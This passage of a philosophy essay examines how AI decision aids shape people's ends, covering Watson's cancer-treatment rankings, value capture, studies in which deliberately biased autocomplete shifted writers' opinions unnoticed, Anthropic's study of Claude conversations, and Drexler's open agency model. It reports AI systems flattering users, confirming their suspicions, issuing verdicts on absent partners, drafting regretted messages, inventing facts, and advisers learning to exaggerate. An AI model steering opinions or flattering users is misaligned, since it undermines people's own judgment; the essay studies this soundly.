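The doctor must also be free to depart from the tool's advice. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, discuss NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient asking for opioids might be addicted to them. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises can get a reputation as overprescribers and risk losing their licences. These risks give doctors a strong reason not to ask what the patient would prefer.

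A second reply is that the tool's maker can state the criterion above the list. Watson apparently showed doctors its disease-free survival figures, so they could tell what the criterion was, but a patient might never see the screen. Disclosure would help more here than with the stacked menu, because Ines has all three treatments in front of her. She can rank the treatments herself if she also sees the quality-of-life figures. Without them, she learns only that the list's order isn't hers.

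McDougall proposed ranking treatments by criteria based on the patient's values, an approach she called value-flexible AI. She thought it could do more than avoid harm, because a tool with questions about values might lead patients and doctors to discuss them when they otherwise wouldn't.

Owen may have no idea whether his weight for survival is 70% or 80%, and his best treatment changes at 75%. If he types in a number just to get past the screen, the ranking will look personal but will rest on a guess. It would be better to tell him that A is his best option only if survival matters to him more than three times as much as quality of life. He can think about that and talk it over at home without having to produce a percentage.

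### What became of Watson

Early studies of Watson measured how often its recommendations matched doctors' choices. Di Nucci and colleagues report that in an Indian study, which disclosed IBM funding, they matched those of a panel of specialists in 96.4% of lung cancer cases and 81% of colon cancer cases. In a Thai study, the overall figure was 83%. Both studies counted a match if the doctors' choice appeared anywhere in the green or amber sections.

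Agreement was lower in some South Korean studies, at around 40%, and the hospitals involved did not adopt the tool. Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen tried it and rejected it, partly because of poor agreement. In 2018, several news outlets reported that internal IBM documents described Watson's advice as often unsafe and incorrect. In 2022, IBM sold much of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

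So Watson's troubles came mainly from doubts about whether its recommendations were medically sound, but McDougall's objection would apply even if they had been medically perfect. Agreement between Watson and the specialists doesn't affect the objection, because if both rank treatments by survival, they can agree about Ines every time and both recommend the wrong treatment for her.

Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest a more relevant measure, value-congruence, which is how well a patient's treatment matches what she values. Researchers use it to study decision aids for patients. By this measure, giving Ines treatment A would count as a failure even if every oncologist in the hospital recommended it. Debrabander and Mertes also distinguish how Watson presents its results, which may affect how a patient decides, from how it produces its knowledge,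 which may affect what she can do in practice. How it produces knowledge matters because adjustable weights need data. If nobody recorded whether patients could still manage stairs, no tool can rank treatments by that.

People now take such questions to chatbots, which may rank the options only through the order of the paragraphs or a phrase like "the gold standard", without displaying a ranking or a criterion. Buijsman and colleagues point out that researchers can often discover an AI system's values from patterns in its answers, without explaining its inner workings, and they cite studies in which ChatGPT's answers tended to match American norms.

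A researcher could test medical advice similarly, by submitting Owen's case many times and changing only what he says he wants. A chatbot that recommends A every time has an end built in. One that switches to C as soon as he mentions comfort has a different fault, because it is reacting to the word without weighing comfort against his children. Its answer when he states no priorities would show which end it assumes.

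### Step counts and law schools

So far, Ines has kept her own priorities, and the ranking hasn't reflected them. She might instead adopt the aim on which the ranking is based. She came to the clinic with a vague wish to get well and stay in her flat, but after an hour of looking at survival percentages, she may find that she is trying to get the highest one.

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes this kind of change. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming, and her surroundings present her with a simple, explicit version of them, which comes to dominate her reasoning without her adapting it to her circumstances. One of Nguyen's relatives went on holiday in Europe with two old friends who wore Fitbits. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily step goal. Nguyen guesses that they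 never decided that walking mattered more than art or friendship.

A person can be captured without noticing any change in what she believes she values. Ines might still tell everyone that the flat matters most, but judge each treatment by its survival figure. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the measure now determines how she applies her values, even though she describes them as she did before.

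His main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the effects of the *US News & World Report* rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings, applicants read about schools, visited them and talked to people. Some schools prepared students for corporate work and others for activism, so choosing between them made applicants ask what they wanted from a legal career. Espeland and Sauder read online discussions among later applicants and found that most seemed to want the "best" school, meaning the highest-ranked one.

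This evidence has limits. Employers read the rankings too, so an applicant who chases a high rank may just want a good job, although Espeland and Sauder thought most applicants cared about rank directly. People who discuss law schools online may also care more about rank than those who don't.

A person can use a measure without being captured by it. A future immigration lawyer may want a well-ranked school for the influence it brings and still choose a lower-ranked one that teaches activism better. Someone can also aim for a daily step count, check after a few months whether she feels healthier, and drop the target if she doesn't.

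### Why a willing customer might still lose

Nguyen thinks the new goal a Fitbit gives people is likely to fit them badly, even though they usually buy one because they want the motivation. He doesn't object to the goal coming from outside, since most values start with parents, teachers and friends.

Nguyen relies here on another of Millgram's ideas, that people learn which goals suit them by living with them. They try a goal out, notice whether they are absorbed or bored, and adjust it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to work his way up the standard scale of difficulty, as most beginners do, and was miserable. He then began looking for elegant climbs and trying to do them gracefully, and came home happy. The scale suits some climbers, but he learned from experience that it didn't suit him. A person who adopts her Fitbit's measure of fitness doesn't adjust her goal in this way,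 and she can't change how the device counts. Nguyen compares her position to agreeing to a software licence, which she can only accept or refuse as a whole.

A measure can fit a patient badly even when the people who chose it meant well. Nguyen takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides, and a hide was enough land to support an average family. A hide was therefore smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only local people could say how big it should be. An acre is the same size everywhere, which is convenient for a distant official, but a family can't tell from the acreage alone whether the land will feed them. Disease-free survival is more like the acre. Hospitals in New York and Bangkok can compare their figures for it, whereas "can still manage her own stairs" means more to Ines but is harder to compare. Di Nucci and colleagues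 warn against letting this convenience decide which measure is used.

Nguyen gives an example from his own career in his 2026 book *The Score*. As the podcast 99% Invisible retells it, he gradually began to judge his success by philosophy rankings without anyone telling him to, and became so bored with his writing that he nearly left the profession. He recovered by ignoring the rankings and following his curiosity.

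Nguyen hesitates over the separate question of whether a captured end is less the person's own. In the abstract, he calls deliberation about one's values a core process of autonomy, but in a note he says he is undecided whether value capture violates autonomy. In an earlier version of the paper he argued that it did, but he gave up that argument after engaging with feminist philosophers who stress how much even the most autonomous people owe their values to others.

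He may have given up too much, because a person can specify an end without having invented it. The surveyor spent a week doing so. Someone who wants to be healthy and accepts ten thousand steps a day as the definition has let a manufacturer specify her end for her. Her goal is still hers to some degree, because she adopted it and could drop it, but she did less to shape it than the surveyor did to shape hers.

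Michael Ridge (2021), in *The Value of Value Capture*, replies to Nguyen's earlier work on games by arguing that value capture can make a life better. His main example is addiction. A recovering alcoholic who judges each drink on its merits may end up drinking every day, because there is always a wedding or a birthday to justify one. He does better if he cares only about the number of days since his last drink, even though that measure is crude. The same holds whenever a series of individually sensible choices would leave a person worse off than blindly following a rule. Ridge also warns that someone who believes one drink ruins everything may give up trying to stay sober after a single drink, a danger that Tampere University's *Value capture in gamification can help deal with addiction* describes as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

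Nguyen could answer that a person can obey the rule at every party and still review it once a year with his doctor, so that he still governs the rule by his richer values. For some people, though, the review is risky because they will use it to talk themselves into drinking. Nguyen can accept this, since he presents value capture as a trade-off that is sometimes worth making. He also thinks large shared projects such as vaccination need precise common targets.

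Ridge's argument doesn't apply in the clinic. Ines chooses a treatment once, or perhaps a few times, rather than facing the same temptation every evening, so she doesn't benefit from a simple number that saves her from thinking about the choice.

### When the doctor's values change

The doctor sees many more of these rankings than any patient does. Buijsman and colleagues ask how decision-support systems affect the autonomy of the professionals who use them. They divide autonomy into competence and authenticity, and consider both within a particular area of work, since a doctor might lose some independence in prescribing but none in the rest of her life. Her competence may suffer because AI systems seldom indicate when they are likely to be wrong, and because unused skills fade.

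The threat to authenticity is that an oncologist's values may change without her noticing. She might start out giving comfort a good deal of weight and, after five years of using a survival ranking, come to think of it as something to discuss if there is time. Buijsman and colleagues hold that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if she is able, at least in principle, to become aware of it. Otherwise she can't judge whether it fits her central commitments. They think such a change is harder to repair than a lost skill, because the doctor will still have her new values even if the hospital removes the AI system.

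Buijsman and colleagues say openly that they are postulating the gradual shift in values, and their evidence for it is suggestive at best. In a 2023 experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who sorted medical images with help from a biased AI system made more errors of the kind it made. After the help was removed, they still made more errors than an unassisted group. But the researchers tested them on only one unassisted task, and misreading images doesn't show that someone's values have changed. Another experiment that Buijsman and colleagues rely on concerned opinions, but about social media rather than patients. A hospital could look for the shift by asking oncologists to choose treatments for the same invented patients before they start using a ranking and again some years later, and comparing them with colleagues who never used one.

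Their condition for authenticity may also rule out less than they fear. People often don't notice their values changing, but the condition requires only that they be able to notice. The oncologist could do so by comparing what she prescribed five years ago with what she prescribes now, though nothing in an ordinary working day gives her a reason to make the comparison.

This makes one of their remedies more useful than the condition itself. They recommend positive friction, features that deliberately slow people down so that they reflect, though they admit it needs more testing. For example, a treatment tool could hide its ranking until the doctor had written down what the patient most wanted. If the top treatment then did nothing for that wish, the doctor could see the mismatch.

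Buijsman and colleagues also recommend systems that adapt to their users' values, rather than the other way round. In a hospital, it matters a great deal whether the user is the doctor or the patient. A tool that learned its weights from the oncologist would rank Ines's treatments by the oncologist's aims, and they might never find out, because the oncologist would agree with the ranking. The weights have to come from Ines, so someone has to ask her about the stairs.

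## Opinions and messages written with an AI assistant: what the studies found

An assistant can also influence what a person wants without giving her a list. Suppose the surveyor opens a blank page to think about her plans, types "In retirement I want to" and pauses. About a second later, the assistant suggests an ending in grey text, "give something back to my community". She can press a key to accept the words or keep typing. In effect, the assistant offers her a new one-item menu each time she pauses.

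Many email programs and word processors now finish people's sentences, and researchers have run experiments to find out whether this changes what people think. Others have studied real conversations in which people asked a chatbot to judge a situation for them or write a whole message.

### Finishing people's sentences

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unassisted writers to argue that it was good, and an assistant that criticised it had an equally large opposite effect. In a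 survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unassisted writers.

The researchers waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought before the task, because people who have already stated an opinion may feel bound to stick to it. The assistant had slightly affected these answers too. Some participants may therefore not have known that their opinion had changed, unlike Beth, the brainwashed philosopher, who was surprised by her new tastes.

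Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, published two further experiments in the journal *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about the use of standardised tests in education. One group wrote unaided. Another got suggestions of about 24 words from the model GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without suggestions.

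Everyone then answered a survey that included unrelated questions to hide its purpose. On a five-point scale, people who had written with the suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the unaided group. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, 1 meant no, 3 meant not sure and 5 meant yes. The average shift was about the same as if half of them had moved from "not sure" to 4.

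For the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks in advance, which the 2023 study had not done. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative, depending on the topic. The opinions of people who saw the suggestions moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, while those of the control group did not move.

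In the first experiment, the list of arguments shifted people's opinions less than the suggestions did. If the suggestions had worked only by giving people reasons, the list should have worked about as well, so some of the effect probably came from seeing the arguments while deciding what to write. But the researchers made this comparison on only one topic, and people may have skimmed the list, which is harder to do with suggestions that keep appearing mid-sentence.

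Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words. They chose to refuse the suggestions, so they may have differed from the others from the start. But in the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If that was also true here, those who refused would have started further from the AI's position, which would make their shift more impressive.

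### Noticing the tilt, and being warned of it

About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. In the 2023 study, only 10% of people noticed a bias towards their own opinion, while 30% noticed a bias against it. The surveyor would probably object if her assistant kept completing her sentences with praise for golf, but she would be much less likely to question it if it kept suggesting something she already half wanted.

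In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. Reports differ on how strong the warning was. Science News compares it to the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes, but in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says they told participants that the AI would be biased or had been.

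Even with the stronger version, a person can do little. If someone tells you that your bathroom scales are wrong, you still don't know your weight unless they also tell you by how much. Similarly, someone who has just written a page about fracking with an assistant can't easily work out how much of her opinion she would have held without it.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes that disclosure will protect people, as it was supposed to do when a college paid for the surveyor's stacked menu. But the surveyor could have acted on that disclosure by ringing her twin or looking for other volunteer work, whereas the people in the experiment had only a short task and no one to consult. Williams-Ceci suggests that a warning might work better beside each suggestion, but none of these experiments tested that.

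### Reading instead of thinking

Interviews with writers help explain why people accept an assistant's bias so calmly. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with an assistant biased one way or the other. They then played each session back to the writer, pausing to ask what the writer had been thinking. They also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, so their study adds detail to the earlier finding but does not independently confirm it.

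People usually begin writing by searching their memory, and the assistant's suggestions could interrupt them. One participant was about to describe using social media to discuss philosophy and hobbies with people who shared those interests when the assistant's text appeared. Another complained that he had stopped to compose his next thought and ended up reading a suggested sentence instead. It takes less effort to decide whether one agrees with a sentence than to think of one, and most of the writers accepted suggestions they broadly agreed with or at least did not dispute.

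A third participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". In the 2023 sessions, people who saw suggestions about a topic were much more likely to write about it, even when Bhat and colleagues excluded the words those people had accepted directly. The writers still felt fully in control because they could delete anything they disliked.

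They were right that they could delete the suggestion. But a suggestion can easily pass the test "Do I disagree with this?", which is close to Christman's test of whether a person resisted the development of a desire. Hardly anyone disagrees with giving something back to the community, so the surveyor could accept the phrase, find nothing wrong with it, and never write what she had been about to type.

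The interviews therefore suggest that a menu may displace options the chooser was about to think of, depending on when she sees it. The menu's contents don't show this effect. If the surveyor had spent ten minutes writing down ideas before asking for suggestions, she might have come up with "something with maps" or "get Dad's letters in order", and would then have had her own ideas to compare with the assistant's four. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the seed of the idea is his. That is a sensible habit, though an end can be one's own without it.

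### What half a point can show

The experiments measured people's opinions about public questions, not their ends, and did so within minutes of the writing task. Participants did not have to act on those opinions, and a person could move half a point on fracking without ever attending a meeting or changing how she voted.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues also did not measure how long the shift lasts. Evidence from other kinds of influence is mixed. In the 2026 experiments that set AI against expert debaters and canvassers, the opinions that AI changed had mostly drifted back when Hackenburg and colleagues asked again five to ten months later. But in one of the choice blindness experiments, people who had argued for an opinion that was not theirs still leaned towards it after a week. Writing an essay with an assistant also involves arguing for something, so some of its effect may last, but no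 one has shown this.

What the experiments do show is that a person's judgement can move without her noticing, through a process she believes she controls. Whether this threatens her authorship depends on how it happens. Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations and says that the experiments were not designed to decide between them. We can apply them to the surveyor by supposing that she writes a page about her retirement with an assistant that leans towards teaching, and afterwards leans towards it herself:

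- She may adjust what she says she wants to match what she has written, because the mismatch is uncomfortable. Psychologists call this cognitive dissonance.
- She may read the page to find out what she wants, as people do with old diaries. This is self-perception.
- Reasons for teaching may simply come to mind more easily than reasons for the river. This is biased scanning.

Biased scanning is the least worrying, because she could correct it by listing reasons for the river. Self-perception is more troubling, because she would be using the assistant's words to find out about herself. A diary is good evidence of what its writer wanted because she wrote it, but the assistant wrote, or at least prompted, part of this page. The risk is greatest for people whose wishes are still vague, and they are also the most likely to write about what they want.

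The failed debriefing also leaves open whether the influence was covert in Colburn's sense. He counts an influence as covert if it would stop explaining a person's commitment once she could see it. The researchers told some people about the bias, and their new opinions survived. But most participants denied that the assistant had changed their own minds, so we still can't tell whether their opinions would have survived if they had accepted that it had.

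### A million and a half conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what people ask a chatbot to do for them by analysing about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are inauthentic or her actions are out of line with her values. In a summary of the study, Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to leave a job. Claude might give him a false idea of how well he would suit other work, which distorts his beliefs. He might begin to weigh salary and titles above the creative work he really values, which distorts his value judgments. Or he might send a cover letter that Claude has filled with qualifications he isn't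 sure of and that leaves out what motivates him, which distorts his actions.

A value judgment is inauthentic under this definition if it does not match the person's own values. Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean deep principles that guide someone across many situations, not passing preferences. They think each person must discover these principles for herself, so an AI that substitutes its own judgment risks disempowering her, even if its intentions are good.

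The definition works well for a designer who has cared about creative work for twenty years and suddenly starts talking about job titles. It is harder to apply to someone whose values are changing for good reasons. When Daniel began to love jazz, his judgments no longer matched what he had cared about before, but nothing had gone wrong. The definition also gives an odd result for Beth if read literally, because her judgments perfectly match the values the brainwashers gave her. To handle both cases, it would need a condition on how a person came by the values her judgments have to match.

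### How an AI model rated the conversations

A conversation seldom reveals what someone valued before it began, so Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for distortion. For value judgments, they looked mainly for signs that users were delegating them to Claude. They rated the potential "none" if Claude helped a user clarify her own values, "mild" if she occasionally asked its opinion on such matters, "moderate" if she regularly asked it to decide what was right, and "severe" if she systematically handed over moral judgment, for example by telling Claude that she trusted only its ethical guidance.

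They first used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to remove plainly irrelevant conversations, such as requests for help with code, which left about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation for all three kinds of distortion and looked for four conditions that might make distortion more likely, such as emotional attachment to the AI or being in a crisis. The table gives the approximate rates among all the conversations.

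| What the conversation might distort | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Delegating a few decisions was fairly common, but handing over decisions in many parts of one's life was very rare. Rates also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of the total. We therefore can't infer much from the overall rate about someone who uses Claude mainly to discuss her marriage.

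In many of the conversations that scored highly for value judgments, people asked whether they had been wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and Claude gave a firm verdict on the partner's character, which they usually accepted. With beliefs, Claude enthusiastically agreed with what people already suspected more often than it invented facts. If other chatbots behave similarly, the security guard's chatbot was unusual in inventing a publishing contract but not in praising his poems so warmly.

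To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations for the three kinds of distortion and the four conditions, making 350 ratings. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Being within one level is a loose test, because there were only four levels and rating a harmless conversation "mild" would still count.

Fifty conversations are also too few to show how often the model makes a rare mistake, and even rare mistakes can distort the count of something rare. A rate of 1 in 2,100 means that Opus marked about 710 conversations as severe for value judgments. If it wrongly did so for one in 300 of the 110,000 it examined, about half of those 710 would be errors. The first filter made errors in the other direction. When the researchers tested it on separate conversations, it removed about 12% of those that the full rating would have marked as moderate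 or severe on some measure. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

One Claude model judged the conversations of others, and if the models all tend to side with whoever is telling the story, the rater may rate such a reply as reasonable. Comparing its ratings with one person's helps, but comparing them with those of several people who disagreed with one another would have been a better check. Anthropic also has an interest in finding that its product rarely harms anyone, but it published unwelcome findings too, including a rise in the rate of moderate and severe potential between late 2024 and late 2025. It could not identify the cause, and the rise appeared only in conversations that users had chosen to rate.

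### Liked at the time

Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, value judgments or actions, got a larger share of thumbs up than average.

People who press these buttons may not be typical. Someone may rate an answer highly because she enjoys hearing that her husband is entirely to blame, or because she wanted a clear answer and got one. Her immediate approval is weak evidence that the judgment is hers, since people in the choice blindness experiments could also defend choices they had not made.

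Approval also matters because developers use people's preferences to train their systems, often through a preference model, which learns to predict which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select among them. This selection did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers.

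### The message that wasn't her

In about 0.018% of the conversations, or roughly 270 of the 1.5 million, Opus found signs that users had acted against their own values. In one group of about fifty, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them through. Many soon regretted it, complaining that the message "wasn't me" and that they should have trusted their own intuition. Sharma and colleagues give these phrases as illustrations, altered to protect privacy. Conversations like these got fewer thumbs up than average.

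Regret is better evidence than immediate approval, but it has to be interpreted. Suppose the surveyor teaches on Wednesdays, and her twin asks her to help at the food bank that day. She asks the assistant to write a refusal, and it produces three firm paragraphs about protecting her "boundaries", a word she has never used about herself. She sends it, and her twin doesn't ring for a month.

She may regret the message simply because it went badly, as people regret many messages they wrote themselves. If she says it wasn't her, she probably means that it described the request to her twin as an imposition, which she had never thought it was. The end was still her own, since she did want to keep her Wednesdays. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studies this problem, defining a distortion as a change in how others perceive a writer and her opinions.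 This can happen even when the writer's own opinions stay the same.

People who came to believe something false and acted on it mostly did not express regret, and they kept rating their conversations above average. They may not have found out yet that the belief was false. The security guard, for example, would presumably still have rated his chatbot positively on the morning of his appointment.

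Sharma and colleagues found no case in the 1.5 million conversations in which Claude had actually distorted someone's value judgments, but their method could hardly have found one. It depended on users coming back to the same conversation and showing that they recognised the harm. A person whose values have really changed will judge the change by her new values, as Beth does, and see nothing to complain about. The researchers also had no confirmed example on which to test this part of their method. The absence of cases is therefore weak evidence that such distortion doesn't happen, but we have no evidence that it does.

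### Asking to be told

Anthropic stresses that people in these conversations were not passively manipulated. They asked what to do, and Claude told them. Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself, and give the example of children following their parents' guidance.

Someone who knows she writes clumsy letters may sensibly ask an AI to write them, as she once asked her daughter. A man who has just lost his wife may want somebody else to decide whether he should go to a party. A rating based on how much people delegate can't separate people like these from users who have lost the habit of deciding anything. It would take more than one conversation to find out whether they can still decide for themselves when they want to.

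People delegate freely, but this settles less than Anthropic's summary suggests. When the surveyor asked her twin to keep her from quitting a course, she knew what she was agreeing to. A woman who asks Claude whether her husband is manipulative may not realise that it has heard only her side and may be inclined to agree with her. If so, she has chosen to defer to Claude in the belief that it is better informed than it is. A friend who had met the husband might have told her that he was like that with everybody before a deadline.

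What she hands over also matters. If she has already decided to end the marriage and asks only for help with the wording, the decision remains hers even if Claude writes every sentence. But if she asks whether she should end it and does whatever Claude answers, she has delegated the decision. The message scripts that Sharma and colleagues describe could belong to either case, so one would have to read the earlier conversation to see where the decision was made.

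### Setting the two kinds of evidence side by side

In the experiments, the researchers assigned the assistants at random, so any difference between the groups was probably caused by the suggestions. The conversations have no comparison group, so we don't know what the people who regretted their messages would have sent without Claude. Someone furious with an ex might have sent something much worse.

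On the other hand, the conversations concerned people's own marriages, jobs and families. The experiments used strangers paid to write about public issues, with models that are now several generations old and that the researchers had deliberately biased. Ordinary assistants might not lean so strongly, but *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) offers some evidence that they do lean. It found that several language models, asked only to improve people's posts about contested topics, shifted the opinions in them. On at least one topic, atheism, the models expressed a positive opinion when asked directly but tended to move people's posts against it. These results make it plausible that ordinary assistants shift the opinions in what people write, but they don't show that the writers' own opinions change.

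The experiments and the conversations also involve different kinds of influence, so we can't simply combine their results. People in the experiments did not ask for an opinion and mostly didn't notice they were getting one, while Claude's users asked for a verdict and knew they were getting it. We can't conclude from the experiments that asking for a verdict changes what someone values, or from the conversations that unrequested suggestions lead to regret.

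Both would benefit from independent studies. The 2023 experiment and its 2026 successors share several authors. No independent team appears to have repeated the analysis of Claude conversations, although the paper has since appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) matches a set of teaching goals for AI literacy to Sharma and colleagues' categories, but it does not test their findings. Its author also says that the matching came after reading their paper and might be a rationalisation.

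Outsiders can't read the conversations, but Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions, so another developer could apply them to its own chatbot's conversations to see whether the pattern is peculiar to Claude. This wouldn't show what people valued before they opened the chat. Researchers would have to ask them beforehand and again some months later.

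## Plans proposed by AI and chosen by people: the tests applied

The people in those studies were using ordinary chatbots and writing aids. One proposal for how people should work with far more capable AI centres on menus. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that very capable AI could be a large collection of services, including one that suggests options for people to choose from, rather than a single machine pursuing its own goals. Holden Karnofsky had earlier drawn a similar distinction between tools and agents. As *Tools versus agents* quotes him, a tool AI calculates which action would maximise some quantity and reports it to the user along with other actions that score well, while an agent AI carries out the best one.

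In a later essay, Drexler called his arrangement an open agency. A person gives a goal to several AI systems, much as one would prompt a chatbot, and they propose many different plans. Other systems criticise and compare the plans, eliminating most of them, and a person chooses from the rest with AI advice. Further systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline, while others monitor the results. His latest synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, adds that the results help people revise "both means and ends". Drexler points out that human institutions already organise big projects this way, and have sent spacecraft to the Moon without any one person understanding everything involved.

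### Why the ends would stay human

Drexler expects people to stay in charge of the goals, partly because a person who types in a goal can replace it by typing another, and can reject any plan she dislikes. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* doubted that goals would be so easy to change, because corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies also consist of many parts, and their goals can be notoriously hard to change. The commenter therefore wanted to examine particular designs.

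Drexler also sees little pressure on people to hand over their most important decisions. A missile defence system has to react faster than a person can, but a strategy lasts for years. If an AI system can make an excellent decision, it can also suggest several excellent options. Even a leader in a hurry could "scan a menu of presumably excellent options" and choose one by instinct.

An adviser may still push its favourite option, and Drexler's remedy is to change what developers reward. Suppose a plan would be worth 60 points to a client who followed it and nothing to one who didn't. An honest description persuades half of clients, and an exaggerated one persuades nine in ten. If developers reward the system for the results its advice produces, it scores an average of 0.5 × 60 = 30 points with honest descriptions and 0.9 × 60 = 54 with exaggerated ones, so it will learn to exaggerate. If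 they reward it only for how well the plan works when followed, it scores 60 with either description and gains nothing by exaggerating. Drexler doesn't claim that this argument is new, and he warns that competition may favour the exaggerating system anyway, because the most appealing advice often sells best.

### When the goal is what the person is asking for

These are good reasons when someone already has a goal. Drexler mentions travel planning, and a traveller who wants to reach Lisbon by Thursday for under £200 can easily see which itineraries meet those limits. His larger examples, such as building a factory or developing a drug, also begin with someone who wants that result.

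The surveyor arrived with little more than the word "useful", so the plans she gets back are candidates for the goal itself. Karnofsky's tool has to be given a quantity to maximise, and she is asking the tool to suggest one.

Drexler's way of rewarding advice has the same gap, because the 60 points have to measure something. Developers might ask users after two years how satisfied they are. A system trained on the answers would gain nothing by exaggerating, but it would gain by offering plans that make people easily satisfied. Elsa, whom the cult trained to love jazz, might well give her new life 95 out of 100. Drexler acknowledges that ruling out plans that meet an objective perversely depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed. He accepts that removing the incentive to manipulate people's choices doesn't rule out such plans. He also says that systems can do harm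 by giving people what they think they want.

He suggests comparing options by Pareto criteria instead of a single score. A plan then drops out only if some other plan is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. This works well for flights, since nobody wants one that costs more, takes longer and leaves at a worse hour. It eliminates few ways of spending ten years, because nearly every plan is best at something when there are enough respects to compare. Among the surveyor's options, the river offers the most fresh air, the town's history the most solitude and a ship's galley the most time at sea. Anything that reduces a thousand plans to four must therefore use a further standard, and that standard can contain an end, as the ranking of cancer treatments did.

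Revising ends in light of results can also lead a person somewhere she wouldn't have chosen to go. Suppose the system reports after a year that 14 of the surveyor's 20 pupils passed an exam, and that recorded lessons would reach 2,000 people. She agrees to record some. A year later it reports that shorter videos keep more viewers. After five years of sensible revisions she may be editing videos alone in a spare room, because the reports covered passes and viewers but not her enjoyment of the company. Drexler's arrangement makes it fairly easy for her to go back to the classroom, since she can reject the latest plan at any time, but she would first have to notice what the reports left out.

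This doesn't undermine Drexler's main argument, which is about preventing powerful AI from pursuing dangerous goals of its own. A system can be safe in that sense and still strongly influence what someone comes to want.

### A thousand plans, then four, then one

To illustrate how large that part might be with invented numbers, suppose the systems generate 1,000 possible plans for the surveyor and cut them to 4, and she picks 1. We can measure the narrowing in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. The cut keeps one plan in 250, which is about 8 bits (log₂ 250). Her choice keeps one in 4, which is 2 bits (log₂ 4). The cut therefore accounts for about 8 of the 10 bits of selection.

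*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses bits to measure how strongly a mind or process steers events towards what it prefers. Yudkowsky started with the proportion of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by those preferences, as the actual one. The number of bits is the base-two logarithm of one divided by that proportion, so reaching the best of 1,024 possible outcomes takes 10 bits.

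Yudkowsky's measure depends on somebody's preferences, while the count of 8 and 2 stays the same whichever four plans the systems pick. Suppose we rank all 1,000 plans by how well they suit the surveyor. If the systems pick four at random, the best of them will rank about 200th on average. By choosing it, she lands in the top fifth, which is worth a little over 2 bits on his measure, all due to her choice. If the systems pick the four best plans, she gets at least 8 bits even if she chooses among them at random.

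The numbers also depend on the starting point. One commenter complained that Yudkowsky's measure seemed to reflect the size of the problem more than anything else. If the systems had started from a million plans, cutting them to four would have settled about 18 bits, and the surveyor would still have settled only 2. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes the starting point explicit by assuming a default, such as what would happen if one did nothing. The surveyor's default was not a random draw from a thousand plans, and she might have bought a greenhouse if left to herself.

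A more serious objection to crediting the system with the eight bits is that if the cut follows the values she stated, it carries her own information. Drexler's synthesis is an example. Claude picked out and summarised the main ideas in his series of articles, and he then steered the revisions and edited the text. Claude must have discarded most of what he had written, but it was selecting from his own arguments under his direction.

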